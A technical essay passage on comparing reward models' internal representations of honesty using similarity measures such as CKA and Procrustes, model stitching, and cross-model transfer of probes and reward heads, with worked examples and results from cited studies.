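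In the first case, A has the reward direction (1, 0) and rewards only honesty, while B has (0, 1) and rewards only length. Their scores are uncorrelated, but the models are identical on every measure because none of the formulas contains the reward direction.

In the second case, both models reward only honesty, so their scores match on every text. But A also represents length where B represents noise, so the models are only half alike by these measures. Low similarity therefore doesn't show that two reward models disagree about honesty.

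In the third case, B represents honesty on a scale ten times as large. The CKA is

$$\frac{10^2 + 1^2}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2+1^2}} = \frac{101}{141.4} \approx 0.71.$$

Even if B's reward direction gives honesty a tenth of the weight that A's does, the two models score every text the same, and CCA shows no difference between them.

The last case is the most worrying for a study of honesty, because B contains no information about honesty and CKA is still almost exactly 1. This happens because both models represent length on a large scale. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA weights each direction by how much variance it accounts for. If honesty accounts for little of the variation between texts, two models could differ completely on it and still have a CKA near 1. *Unraveling Syntax*, a 2025 paper on how language models learn grammars, also warns that CKA does not identify which features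 two models share.

CCA ignores stretching, which seems appropriate for comparing the scores of finished reward models, since the reward direction can compensate for it. Kornblith and colleagues argue that scale matters for other reasons. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns faster along directions with more variance, and networks trained from different random starting points tend to share the directions with the most variance. Scale could therefore affect how a reward model changes with further training, but it has no effect on the model's current scores.

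### How many texts a comparison needs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations, such as CCA, gives the same result for all hidden states with at least as many independent directions as there are texts. With 4,096 entries per hidden state and 1,000 texts, CCA will generally find perfect correlations between any two models, even if one outputs random numbers. To avoid this, a researcher needs many more texts than entries, or must first reduce the hidden states to a few main directions.

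CKA doesn't break down so completely, but small samples inflate it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the inflation grows with the number of entries relative to the number of texts. For unrelated random hidden states with $d$ entries that vary equally and independently, the expected CKA on $n$ texts is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 4,096 entries, that is 0.80 on 1,000 texts and 0.29 on 10,000. Real hidden states vary mainly along fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it can still be far from zero.

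Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling. They pair each text's hidden state in A with a randomly chosen text's hidden state in B, compute the similarity, and repeat this many times. A score counts as zero unless it exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled scores, and they rescale the rest so that 1 remains the maximum. If the threshold is 0.80, for example, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

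They found that searching for matching layers inflates the scores further. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 scores will be high partly by chance. Searching for the best match in the shuffled data too corrects for this. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) instead averages CKA over every pair of layers. For reward models, it is simpler to compare the last layers, since the reward comes directly from them.

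Separately built models can pass the shuffling test easily. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five models, each trained mainly on a different language by a different group, using translations of the same sentences. The average CKA was 0.71, versus 0.18 after shuffling. The models therefore represent sentences in related ways, but CKA doesn't provide a map from one model's hidden states to another's.

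### Tests against known differences

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design from different random starting points. As a simple check of each similarity measure, they found the most similar layer in another network for each layer and counted how often it was the corresponding one. The layers matched 99.3% of the time using CKA and between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time using the various forms of CCA. All the measures passed the check on transformers, the type of network used for language models.

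Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, wanted a similarity measure to respond to changes in what a model can do. In one test, they deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with those that varied least. They then trained a probe on what remained to tell positive from negative film reviews. They considered the deletion detectable once the distance between the reduced and original layers exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained with different random seeds.

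| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80%, and guessing gives 50%. CKA therefore missed the loss of more than half of the useful information, as we would expect from the example with a dominant length feature. PWCCA had the opposite fault, putting the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

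Ding and colleagues then measured how well each distance tracked differences in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models.

| What varied between models | Measured ability | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted directions | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
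| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was the most consistent, but the type of difference between the models mattered more than the choice of measure. All three measures did well when the models differed drastically, for example because of missing directions, but badly when separately trained models differed only on unusual inputs. Two leading reward models with similar benchmark scores are closer to the second case.

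*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, applied six tests to 24 similarity measures on language, image and graph models. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, so a measure's success in one field is weak evidence of its value in another.

One of their tests comes close to the question of whether two reward models rely on the same features. They trained models on texts containing an artificial clue that matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. Models trained with equally reliable clues should be more similar to one another than to the rest. In the published example for images, CKA and Procrustes separated the groups perfectly, with a score of 1.00. For BERT on film reviews, CKA scored 0.38, Procrustes 0.43 and PWCCA 0.32, and the best of the 24 measures reached only 0.64. A researcher therefore can't count on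 any of these measures to reveal that one reward model relies on honesty and another on length.

In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how well the measures separate families of models. They grouped 35 image models by design and training method, then divided the gap between the average similarity within and across families by the typical spread of the similarities. CKA scored 3.91, Procrustes 2.96, PWCCA 1.55 and SVCCA 1.02. But sensitivity to model family may be a drawback in a study of reward models, because a low CKA between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model might reflect only their different base models, not a difference in how they treat honesty.

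CKA can also be higher when models disagree than when they agree. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families. The average CKA was 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. Networks with random weights also had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high CKA need not come from anything the models learned.

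Sample size may explain part of the first result, because the number of problems varied between groups and raw CKA rises as the number of texts falls. The five problems that every model solved had a CKA of 0.912, but we would expect a high value anyway with five texts and thousands of entries.

Behaviour can also change while CKA stays almost constant. In *PRISM* (2026), reinforcement learning improved language models' benchmark results, but CKA between the hidden states before and after training stayed above 0.998 at every layer. The improvement must have come from changes that were too small, or in directions with too little variance, to affect CKA much.

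### Relating hidden states to the reward

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of reward models by CKA, and agreement between their scores doesn't show that their hidden states are similar. According to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), two models with identical output probabilities have the same hidden states up to an invertible linear map if one of them meets a diversity condition, which roughly requires the weight vectors for its different outputs to cover every direction of the hidden state. A reward model has only one such vector, so identical rewards leave nearly all of the hidden state undetermined. Even models with many outputs can have different hidden states if their output probabilities are close but not identical. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models arbitrarily close to the best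 possible fit can still have dissimilar representations.

The published work on reward models instead relates hidden states to the reward within each model. As before, the average reward gap between honest and dishonest texts is $w \cdot d$, where $d$ is the average difference between their hidden states. The gap depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$w \cdot d = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\cos\theta.$$

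Many analyses report only the cosine, because it doesn't depend on the length of either vector.

Comparing the cosine across models is risky because it can differ even when two models give identical scores to every text. Suppose A's hidden state has one coordinate for honesty and one for length, and its reward direction $w$ is (1, 1). One unit of honesty moves the hidden state by $d$ = (1, 0), so $w \cdot d = 1$ and the cosine is 0.71. B holds honesty on a scale ten times as large, but its reward direction is (0.1, 1), so it gives every text the same score as A. One unit of honesty moves B's hidden state by (10, 0), so $w \cdot d$ is still 1, but the cosine is only 0.10.

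The largest cosines that Nadaf found with the library reward-lens, 0.340 in Skywork and 0.080 in ArmoRM, therefore don't show that Skywork rewards those concepts more strongly. A better comparison would divide $w \cdot d$ by the spread of each model's rewards on ordinary responses. Both cosines are well above chance, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ with the reward direction.

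Some of the concept directions may also be mislabelled. In Skywork, the confidence direction had a cosine of 0.261 and the hedging direction 0.245, so both point towards a higher reward, although the concepts are near opposites. In the same study's small test with paired texts, Skywork gave confident wording lower rewards. One explanation is that all six directions partly reflect a shared quality, such as how complete or well written the example texts were.

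Nadaf also added each concept direction to the model's activations in varying amounts and measured the effect on the reward. In Skywork, the reward rose linearly, by 1.002 points per unit for agreement and 0.711 for hedging. These slopes provide little independent support for the cosines, because dividing each slope by its cosine gives between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts. A nearly constant ratio follows arithmetically if the direction is added close to where the model computes the reward.

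Projections can mislead researchers more seriously when used to find where in the network a preference comes from. Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds a vector to the hidden state. Apart from a final normalisation step, the reward is the sum of these vectors' projections on the reward direction. Nadaf calculated these projections for about 695 preference pairs in each model. In Skywork, the last three feed-forward parts nearly always had some of the largest projections.

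To find out which parts mattered causally, Nadaf replaced each part's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected answer and measured how much the reward changed. Projections did not predict these changes well. Across the 64 parts, the average rank correlation between projection and causal effect was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. For one pair about helpfulness, the last feed-forward part had the largest projection, 5.60 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect, while replacing that of the first feed-forward part changed the reward by 30.31 points.

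This causal test covered only one pair for each of three qualities in each model, six in all, so the averages are imprecise. The mismatch is still plausible, since every later layer depends on the first one, while other late parts can compensate for a change in the last one. At the final hidden state, $w \cdot d$ still equals the reward gap by definition. But large projections in the same parts of two reward models don't show that the models compute honesty in the same place.

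#### Probes across many reward models

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used probes to compare more reward models in *Probing Preference Representations*. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not honesty. For each quality, they kept the reward model fixed and trained a linear classifier on its final hidden states, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers. The table shows accuracy on about 1,000 other answers, in the version of the benchmark with two labels per quality.

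| Quality | GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | Eurus-RM-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct baseline | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 71.1 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 72.6 | 72.1 | 69.4 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 69.9 | 72.7 | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 91.1 | 90.9 | 89.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.1 | 82.2 |
| Average | 79.6 | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.4 |

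Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their hidden states, but their results clearly support this only for harmlessness. Several of RM-Gemma-2B's results are identical to those of other models, including 90.9 for complexity and 82.2 for verbosity, most likely because these probes gave the most common label to every answer. If so, always guessing the most common label would average 74.4% without using the hidden states, and almost no probe would do much better on any quality except harmlessness. Reporting the accuracy of this baseline beside each probe's would show whether this explanation is right.

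They also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs and used each to train a policy. Probe accuracy on each quality, measured on a harder task with three labels, correlated at more than 0.8 with the policy's performance on that quality. More training data could have improved both, so the correlation doesn't show that a better representation of correctness, for example, made the policy more correct.

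Another of their methods measures how far an answer's hidden state lies from the typical hidden states for each quality. They take a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that quality. But the distance doesn't involve the reward direction, so it would be the same in a model that represents the quality but doesn't reward it.

### Using similarity in an invariance test

A similarity score cannot establish or rule out any level of measurement invariance between two reward models. In the example with two features, CKA was 1 when the models' loadings on honesty were completely different and 0.5 when they were equal. The measures also have no equivalent of an intercept, because subtracting each column's average removes any constant difference between the models.

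Hidden states become more useful once a test on the scores has found a difference. Suppose B's loading on honesty is low only for reports about failed tasks. Subtracting the hidden state of the dishonest answer from that of the honest answer to the same prompt removes most of the effect of the topic. Doing this for 50 prompts in each of four settings gives 200 difference vectors per model. If the vectors for failed tasks point the same way as the others in A but not in B, B probably represents this kind of honesty separately. If they point the same way in both models, the low loading needs another explanation, such as a smaller change in B's hidden state or a competing feature that lowers the reward.

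Stretching could distort this comparison too, since it changes the angles between vectors. The researcher should therefore reduce each model's hidden states to their main directions and rescale them so that ordinary texts vary equally along each one. The reduction must keep enough directions to preserve information about honesty, which the researcher can check with a probe. CKA on the difference vectors would then measure how similar the two models' patterns are, and shuffling the prompts would provide the baseline. This proposed design would need a trial on reward models with a planted difference before anyone relied on it.

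Nearly identical hidden states can also be a sign that two reward models are likely to share errors, which makes their agreement about honesty weaker evidence. The comparison should focus on late layers, because early layers may look alike in any models that share a base model. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning changed the later layers most in all four language models it examined.

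## Stitching models and transferring concept directions

Stitching joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a simple trained map, so that one model's hidden states can be used inside the other. Similarity measures such as CKA only measure how alike the two models' states are. Researchers also use these maps to transfer a single direction, such as a truthfulness probe, between models. The same method could apply reward model A's reward direction to reward model B's hidden states, which would help show whether B's states contain the information that A rewards.

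### How stitching works

To stitch the first part of model B to the last part of model A, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Freeze both models so that training cannot change them, and choose a layer in each.
2. Run a text through B up to the chosen layer, which gives the hidden state $h_B$.
3. Convert it with an affine map, $M h_B + c$, into a vector of the size that A uses.
4. Pass the result through A's remaining layers and record the output.
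5. Compare the joined network's performance with A's own. If A classifies 90% of texts correctly and the joined network 81%, the relative accuracy is 0.9.

The map has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the task itself. There are two common ways to fit it. Direct matching makes the converted states as close as possible to A's own states on the same texts:

$$\min_{M,c}\ \sum_x \lVert M h_B(x) + c - h_A(x)\rVert^2.$$

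Task-loss matching ignores A's own states and makes the joined network's output as accurate as possible:

$$\min_{M,c}\ \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(A_{\text{rest}}(M h_B(x) + c),\, y\big).$$

Here $A_{\text{rest}}$ stands for A's remaining layers, $y$ is the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) checked both methods on image classifiers. They trained ten convolutional networks and ten small vision transformers. Networks of the same type differed only in their random starting points. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching check and also tested whether each layer was most similar to itself. The table shows how often each method picked the expected layer.

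| Method | Itself, convolutional | Itself, transformer | Same depth in another network, convolutional | Same depth in another network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance between states | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |

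With task-loss matching, the best match for a transformer layer was usually a different layer of the same network. Balogh and Jelasity traced this to the hidden states that the map produces. Task-loss matching trains the map only to get the output right, so the map can give the receiving layers states unlike any they received in training. Detectors trained to recognise a layer's ordinary states could in most cases separate them completely from the task-loss-matched states. This happened even with some layers stitched to themselves, where leaving the state unchanged would have been a perfect solution.

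High accuracy after task-loss matching is therefore weak evidence that two models have similar representations. Low accuracy is more informative, because it means that even a map trained for the task could not connect the models well. Direct matching is safer but still unreliable. Each transformer had 12 layers, and using accuracy after direct matching to pick the correct layer worked only 12% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

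Direct matching can also be too strict, because it counts errors in the hidden state that the later layers ignore. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a compromise: fitting the map so that the joined network also reproduces the receiving model's states at each later layer before the output. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control, since any success there must come largely from the map and the receiving layers.

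### Why probes and steering directions need different rules

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used direct matching to fit affine maps between smaller and larger language models from the same family (Pythia, GPT-2 or Gemma 2). They trained a map in each direction, with a penalty when the two maps failed to undo each other. When the smaller model supplied the hidden states and the larger one finished the computation, next-token prediction loss was 11% to 39% higher than the larger model's own. In the other direction, it was 8% to 17% higher than the smaller model's own.

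They then used the maps to move probes and steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden state to change what the model writes. Suppose the two maps are

$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + c_B, \qquad h_A \approx M_{B\to A}\,h_B + c_A.$$

Adding a steering vector $\delta$ to A's state corresponds to adding $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$ to B's state, because the constant cancels. For a probe $w_A$, the researcher wants B's hidden state to give the score that A's would have given:

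$$w_A\cdot h_A \approx w_A\cdot(M_{B\to A}\,h_B + c_A) = (M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}.$$

Transferring the steering vector from A to B therefore uses the map from A to B, while transferring the probe from A to B uses the transpose of the map from B to A.

Using the wrong rule can give badly wrong scores. In the earlier example, model A's hidden state is (honesty, length) and model B's is (10 × honesty, length). One unit of honesty moves A's state by (1, 0) and B's by (10, 0), which matches the steering rule. A probe (1, 1) in A adds honesty to length. The probe rule turns it into (0.1, 1), which gives the same total in B. The steering rule would turn it into (10, 1), which gives honesty 100 times too much weight.

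A reward direction reads the hidden state, so it moves like a probe. The change $d$ that honesty makes to the hidden state moves like a steering vector. If each map undoes the other, the loading stays the same:

$$(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)\cdot(M_{A\to B}\,d) = w_A\cdot(M_{B\to A}M_{A\to B}\,d) = w_A\cdot d.$$

Rotations are a special case, because the transpose of a rotation is its reverse, and so both rules give the same vector.

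Chen and colleagues moved a probe from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. Averaged over eight classification tasks, it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering transferred less reliably, as vectors that changed the language of Gemma 2's replies worked well after the move for some languages and poorly for others. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved steering vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal between sizes of Llama 3. They fitted their map on the vectors that each model uses to score possible next tokens. Both studies used models from the same family, which share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data, so neither shows whether a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model would match.

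### Moving probes between model families

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested probe transfer across families with six chat models of roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, giving 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran 600 unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset through both models and fitted a Procrustes rotation between the hidden states about 60% of the way through each network. They then rotated a probe from the first model into the second without using any labels from the second.

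AUROC measures how well a probe separates two classes, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The share kept is the moved probe's AUROC minus 0.5, divided by the same difference for a probe trained in the target model. For example, if the moved probe scores 0.80 and the target's own probe scores 0.90, the share kept is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. The table shows results for probes that use the difference between the class means, which transferred best.

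| Texts | Moved probe | Target's own probe | Share kept, 12 Qwen and Gemma pairs | Share kept, 18 pairs involving Llama or OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 0.98 | 0.98 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Safe and unsafe requests (XSTest) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

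The AUROC columns cover the Qwen and Gemma pairs. In the first three rows, the labels describe a property of the prompt, and the probes lost almost no performance when transferred. Truthfulness transferred less well. Logistic regression makes a better truthfulness probe within one model, and the transferred probe kept only 74% of that better probe's performance.

AUROC measures only ranking, and a score can rank texts well even if its zero point has shifted, so these results resemble a test of loadings more than a test of intercepts. When Alpman and Altun set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of harmless prompts, the moved probe wrongly flagged 31% of XSTest's safe requests. The target model's own probe flagged 27%, so the change of texts caused most of the increase.

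Transfer was weakest for sycophancy, where the probe had to predict from the prompt whether a model would change its answer to match the user's opinion. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-difference probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression, partly because the models gave in on different prompts. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.26, where 1 is perfect, so a probe that correctly predicted when A would give in was often wrong about B. On prompts where the user's opinion opposed each model's own answer, this disagreement explained nearly all of the drop for the mean-difference probes. On the full set of 300 prompts, it explained 31%, and the rest came from the direction transferring poorly. The data cover only 32 claims and four models. For reward models, researchers would label the texts, so the labels would be the same for A and B, and only poor transfer of the direction could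 cause a drop.

#### Maps that fit better and transfer worse

Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps, including ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) and small neural networks. With 600 sentences, these maps brought the converted hidden states closer to the actual ones, with an average cosine of 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the rotation. But the moved probes performed worse, with a typical AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. The order was the same with 20,000 sentences, so a lack of data alone doesn't explain the flexible maps' lower AUROC.

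The flexible maps lose information in directions along which representations of ordinary text vary little. On the 20,000 sentences, the top quarter of directions held 97.3% of the variance, but about 20% of the truthfulness probe and 40% of the mathematics probe lay outside them. A map that minimises the error on ordinary sentences can shrink the low-variance directions with little increase in error. Ridge regression shrank the quarter with the least variance about seven times as much as the quarter with the most.

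Suppose a probe in model A gives a weight of 1 to truth, a direction with little variance, and 0.2 to topic, a direction with much more. A rotation preserves the ratio of these weights. A map that shrinks the truth direction sevenfold changes them to 0.14 and 0.2, so the transferred probe depends more on topic than on truth. Honesty probably explains little of the variation between ordinary responses, so a map can fit well overall and still fail to transfer it.

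Changing the texts used to fit the map helped more than making the map more flexible. When Alpman and Altun fitted the rotation on unlabelled texts from the same domain as the task, the truthfulness score rose by about 0.05, to 0.86, although part of the gain came from texts with matching templates.

The moved and native probes can also point in different directions. On the mathematics problems, their cosine was only about 0.13, but the moved probe kept roughly 95% of the performance. Many directions can separate the same two groups of texts, so a low cosine between concept directions is poor evidence that two models lack a shared concept.

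### Reading a concept and changing it

A good probe for a concept can still be a poor steering direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared probing and steering for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it.

Within each model, they tried a range of directions, from the mean difference between the two classes to a direction adjusted to avoid features that vary a lot within each class, which add noise to a probe's score. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. They also compared how well the directions steered the model at the same side effect, measured as the change in its predictions on neutral text. For truthfulness, but with the standard amount of adjustment, the probe changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much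 as the mean difference did.

They then transferred probes and mean differences between the models, each under its own rule, using maps fitted by ridge regression on neutral text. Six ordered pairs of models and two concepts gave 12 cases. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. The transferred mean differences had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 cases, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe did.

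Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count 0.8 or more as strong sharing and less than 0.5 as weak sharing. By these criteria, two cases showed strong sharing for both probes and steering, one showed it for probes only, and nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering figure fell between 0.5 and 0.8. They describe the result as a tendency.

Part of the gap may come from the scale of measurement, because a noticeably worse probe can still keep most of the target's AUROC when that AUROC is close to 1. When the distance between the two classes is measured in standard deviations instead, the moved probes kept 65% to 79% of it and beat steering in only 9 of 12 cases. The maps explained 13% to 47% of the variance in the test texts, compared with 48% to 70% in neutral text, so some of the lost steering effect may come from errors in the maps. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) reports that deception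 probes worked across three small models while the deception direction failed at steering, but most of the lies came from one prompt template.

A reward model reads its final score from a hidden state, so the better results for probes are encouraging, but they don't show that two models use the concept of honesty the same way in their earlier layers.

### One concept or several

Truthfulness scores can look completely different in separately trained models. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. The probe had to separate answers supported by a given context from invented ones, and they called its accuracy the head's Truth Score. They then compared the scores of heads at the same position in two models.

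The correlation was 0.77 to 0.98 between a base model and versions of it extended to handle images, when both used comparable test data. It was only 0.10 between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B. After the researchers used a Procrustes rotation to convert Vicuna's probes for use in Mistral, the converted probes' scores correlated at 0.31 with Mistral's own. The researchers conclude that the two families partly share a concept of truthfulness but represent it in different coordinates.

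Neither figure measures how much of the concept is shared. The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, and the rotation doesn't change it, so two networks could have heads that encode truth equally well in different positions and still show a low correlation. The rotation was also fitted to both models' trained probes, whereas Alpman and Altun's rotation used no labels. Some of the rise to 0.31 could come from fitting the rotation to the same Mistral probes whose scores were then used to test it. Repeating the procedure with Mistral's heads shuffled would show how much.

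Even a single model may not have one concept of honesty. Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truth nearly fail on sycophantic lying. They also tested a case in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie. A probe trained on these lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance. Its training data labeled true statements as lies, so the probe had apparently learned something about literal truth and applied it backwards.

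Ying and colleagues then searched for directions at different levels of generality. They found several mutually perpendicular directions that each separated truth from falsehood in every domain. After removing these general directions, the researchers still found others that worked in one domain but were near chance elsewhere. Steering along domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced performance. The general direction may therefore be readable but have little influence on what the model does.

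These results count against treating honesty as a single concept, but they don't support treating every kind of honesty as separate. A researcher who moves a probe for factual truth from model A to model B has tested only whether the models share that kind of truth. Sycophancy and reports about failed tasks need their own tests. The latent variable in an invariance test has the same limitation, because two reward models could share a general honesty variable and still differ in a domain-specific part that affects the reward.

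### Moving a reward head

The test proposed here moves model A's reward head, which consists of its reward direction $w_A$ and constant $b_A$, onto model B's hidden states. The researcher fits a map from B's final hidden states to A's and computes

$$\tilde r = w_A\cdot(M_{B\to A}\,h_B + c_A) + b_A.$$

Once the researcher has put both models' rewards on one scale, the difference between them splits into two parts:

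$$r_A - r_B = (r_A - \tilde r) + (\tilde r - r_B).$$

The first part is the portion of the gap that A's head fails to recover from B's hidden states. The second compares two ways of scoring the same hidden states, so it comes from how B scores the information in them. In the earlier example with four settings, one unit of honesty in self-reports raised the reward by 0.7 in A and 0.1 in B after rescaling. If A's head gives 0.65 on B's hidden states, missing information accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.6 gap, and B's own scoring accounts for the other 0.55.

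If the moved head fails, either B lacks the information or the map didn't preserve it. Training a probe directly on B's hidden states, with labelled texts from the same setting, helps to tell which.

| A's head on B's states | Probe trained in B | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces A's preference for honesty | Works | B holds the information but rewards it differently |
| Fails | Works | B holds the information in a direction that the map misses |
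| Fails | Fails | B lacks the information, or holds it in a form that a linear probe can't read |

#### Fitting the map

The difference between direct matching and task-loss matching can disappear in this test. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be matrices of the two models' hidden states, with a row for each text and every column centred on zero. If the researcher fits the map by least squares, the moved reward direction is

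$$M_{B\to A}^\top w_A = (H_B^\top H_B)^{-1}H_B^\top (H_A w_A).$$

The last bracket is the list of A's rewards, apart from a constant, so the formula is the same as for a linear regression that predicts A's rewards from B's hidden states. With a linear head and least squares, matching thousands of entries therefore gives the same result as matching one score.

The meaning of the result therefore depends on which texts the researcher uses to fit the map. If the researcher fits it on honesty pairs, the test becomes another trained probe and shows only that B's states contain enough information to predict A's scores. If the researcher fits it on ordinary responses about other subjects and it still works on honesty pairs, the two models also place honesty in corresponding directions. Either way, the researcher needs many more texts than the thousands of entries in a hidden state, and separate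 texts for the final comparison. Subtracting each prompt's average hidden state first would remove the arbitrary constants.

A rotation is not equivalent to regression because it must preserve the lengths of the directions it maps and the angles between them. Alpman and Altun compared their rotation with a regression that predicted only the probe's score. The rotation's AUROC was 0.034 higher when the fitting texts were unrelated to the tasks, and the two methods tied when the texts came from the tasks' own domains.

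A rotation can't undo stretching. If B represents honesty on a scale ten times as large as A does, the rotated head will weight honesty ten times too heavily. It will still rank the honest answer first in every pair matched for other features, so the error would not affect AUROC. A rotation is therefore enough to check whether the moved head scores the honest answer higher, but estimating a loading requires a map that can change scale. If heads moved with the two kinds of map disagree about which answer is better, the researcher should not draw a conclusion from either.

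#### Precedents

Nobody appears to have published this test with two reward models. The nearest precedent is *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), which used an affine map to pass one chat model's final hidden states to another model's frozen output layer. Some of the 34 model pairs produced coherent text. Success depended strongly on how similar the two tokenizers were, and source models with fewer than 4 billion parameters did badly. A tokenizer mismatch should matter less for reward models, which need only one hidden state at the end of a finished response, but this is untested.

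Transfer also worked better in one direction. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Llama3-8B scored 58% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 70%. Qwen's hidden states with Llama's output layer scored 68%, while Llama's hidden states with Qwen's output layer scored 48%. The source of the hidden states thus mattered more than the source of the output layer. Reward heads could behave similarly, so both directions are worth testing. If B's hidden states contain more relevant information than A's, A's head may do better on B's states than on A's, and a difference between $\tilde r$ and $r_A$ would not mean that B lacks information.

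Gorbett and Jana's method worked only in the last one or two layers, whereas the probes in the other two studies transferred well from the middle of the network. A probe has to read only one concept, which requires much less than supplying everything the remaining layers need. The final hidden state is also the natural place to compare reward models. Nadaf projected the hidden states at each layer onto the reward direction and found that, in Skywork, the gap between better and worse responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. A successful transfer that late in the network would not show whether the two models reached their scores by similar steps.

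*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) joins part of an image generator to the later part of a reward model for images, in order to score unfinished images. The join consists of a linear map and a small neural network. It failed when it entered the reward model beyond the early blocks, so nearly all of the reward model had to be kept. The study doesn't compare what two reward models represent.

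#### How the test could go wrong

A high correlation between $\tilde r$ and A's rewards on ordinary responses is weak evidence that $\tilde r$ treats honesty as A does. If honesty accounts for 4% of the variance in A's rewards, a moved head that reproduces everything except honesty will still correlate with them at $\sqrt{0.96} \approx 0.98$. The researcher therefore has to compare the reward gaps within honesty pairs of matched length, separately for each setting.

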